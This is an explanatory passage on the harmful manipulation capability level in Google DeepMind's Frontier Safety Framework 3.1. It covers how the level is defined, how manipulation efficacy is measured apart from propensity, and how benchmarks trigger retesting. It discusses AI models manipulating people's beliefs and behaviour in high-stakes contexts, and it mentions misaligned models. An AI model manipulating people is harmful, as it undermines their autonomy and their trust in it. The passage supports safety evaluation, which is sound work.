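Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines its harmful manipulation level by capability. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

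The level concerns misuse, where the harmful intention comes from a person, so a model can reach the level without any tendency to manipulate unprompted. The relevant evidence is how well the model manipulates when someone instructs and equips it to do so. The 70% in the table would be only a starting point, because it covers the attempts the model chose to make. The company considers propensities elsewhere in the framework, for example when it judges whether its safeguards against misaligned models are adequate. In a post about its manipulation experiments (Google DeepMind, 2026), the company also explains that measuring efficacy and propensity separately helps it design more targeted safeguards.

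Adjusting for general capability would defeat the purpose of such a threshold. If a model's ability to manipulate grew exactly as fast as its capability index predicted, its residual would stay at zero even as the model crossed the threshold. The framework instead uses general benchmarks to help decide when to retest a model. When a new version performs materially better on them, Google DeepMind considers whether its earlier safety assessment still holds and, if that is in doubt, tests the dangerous capabilities again.
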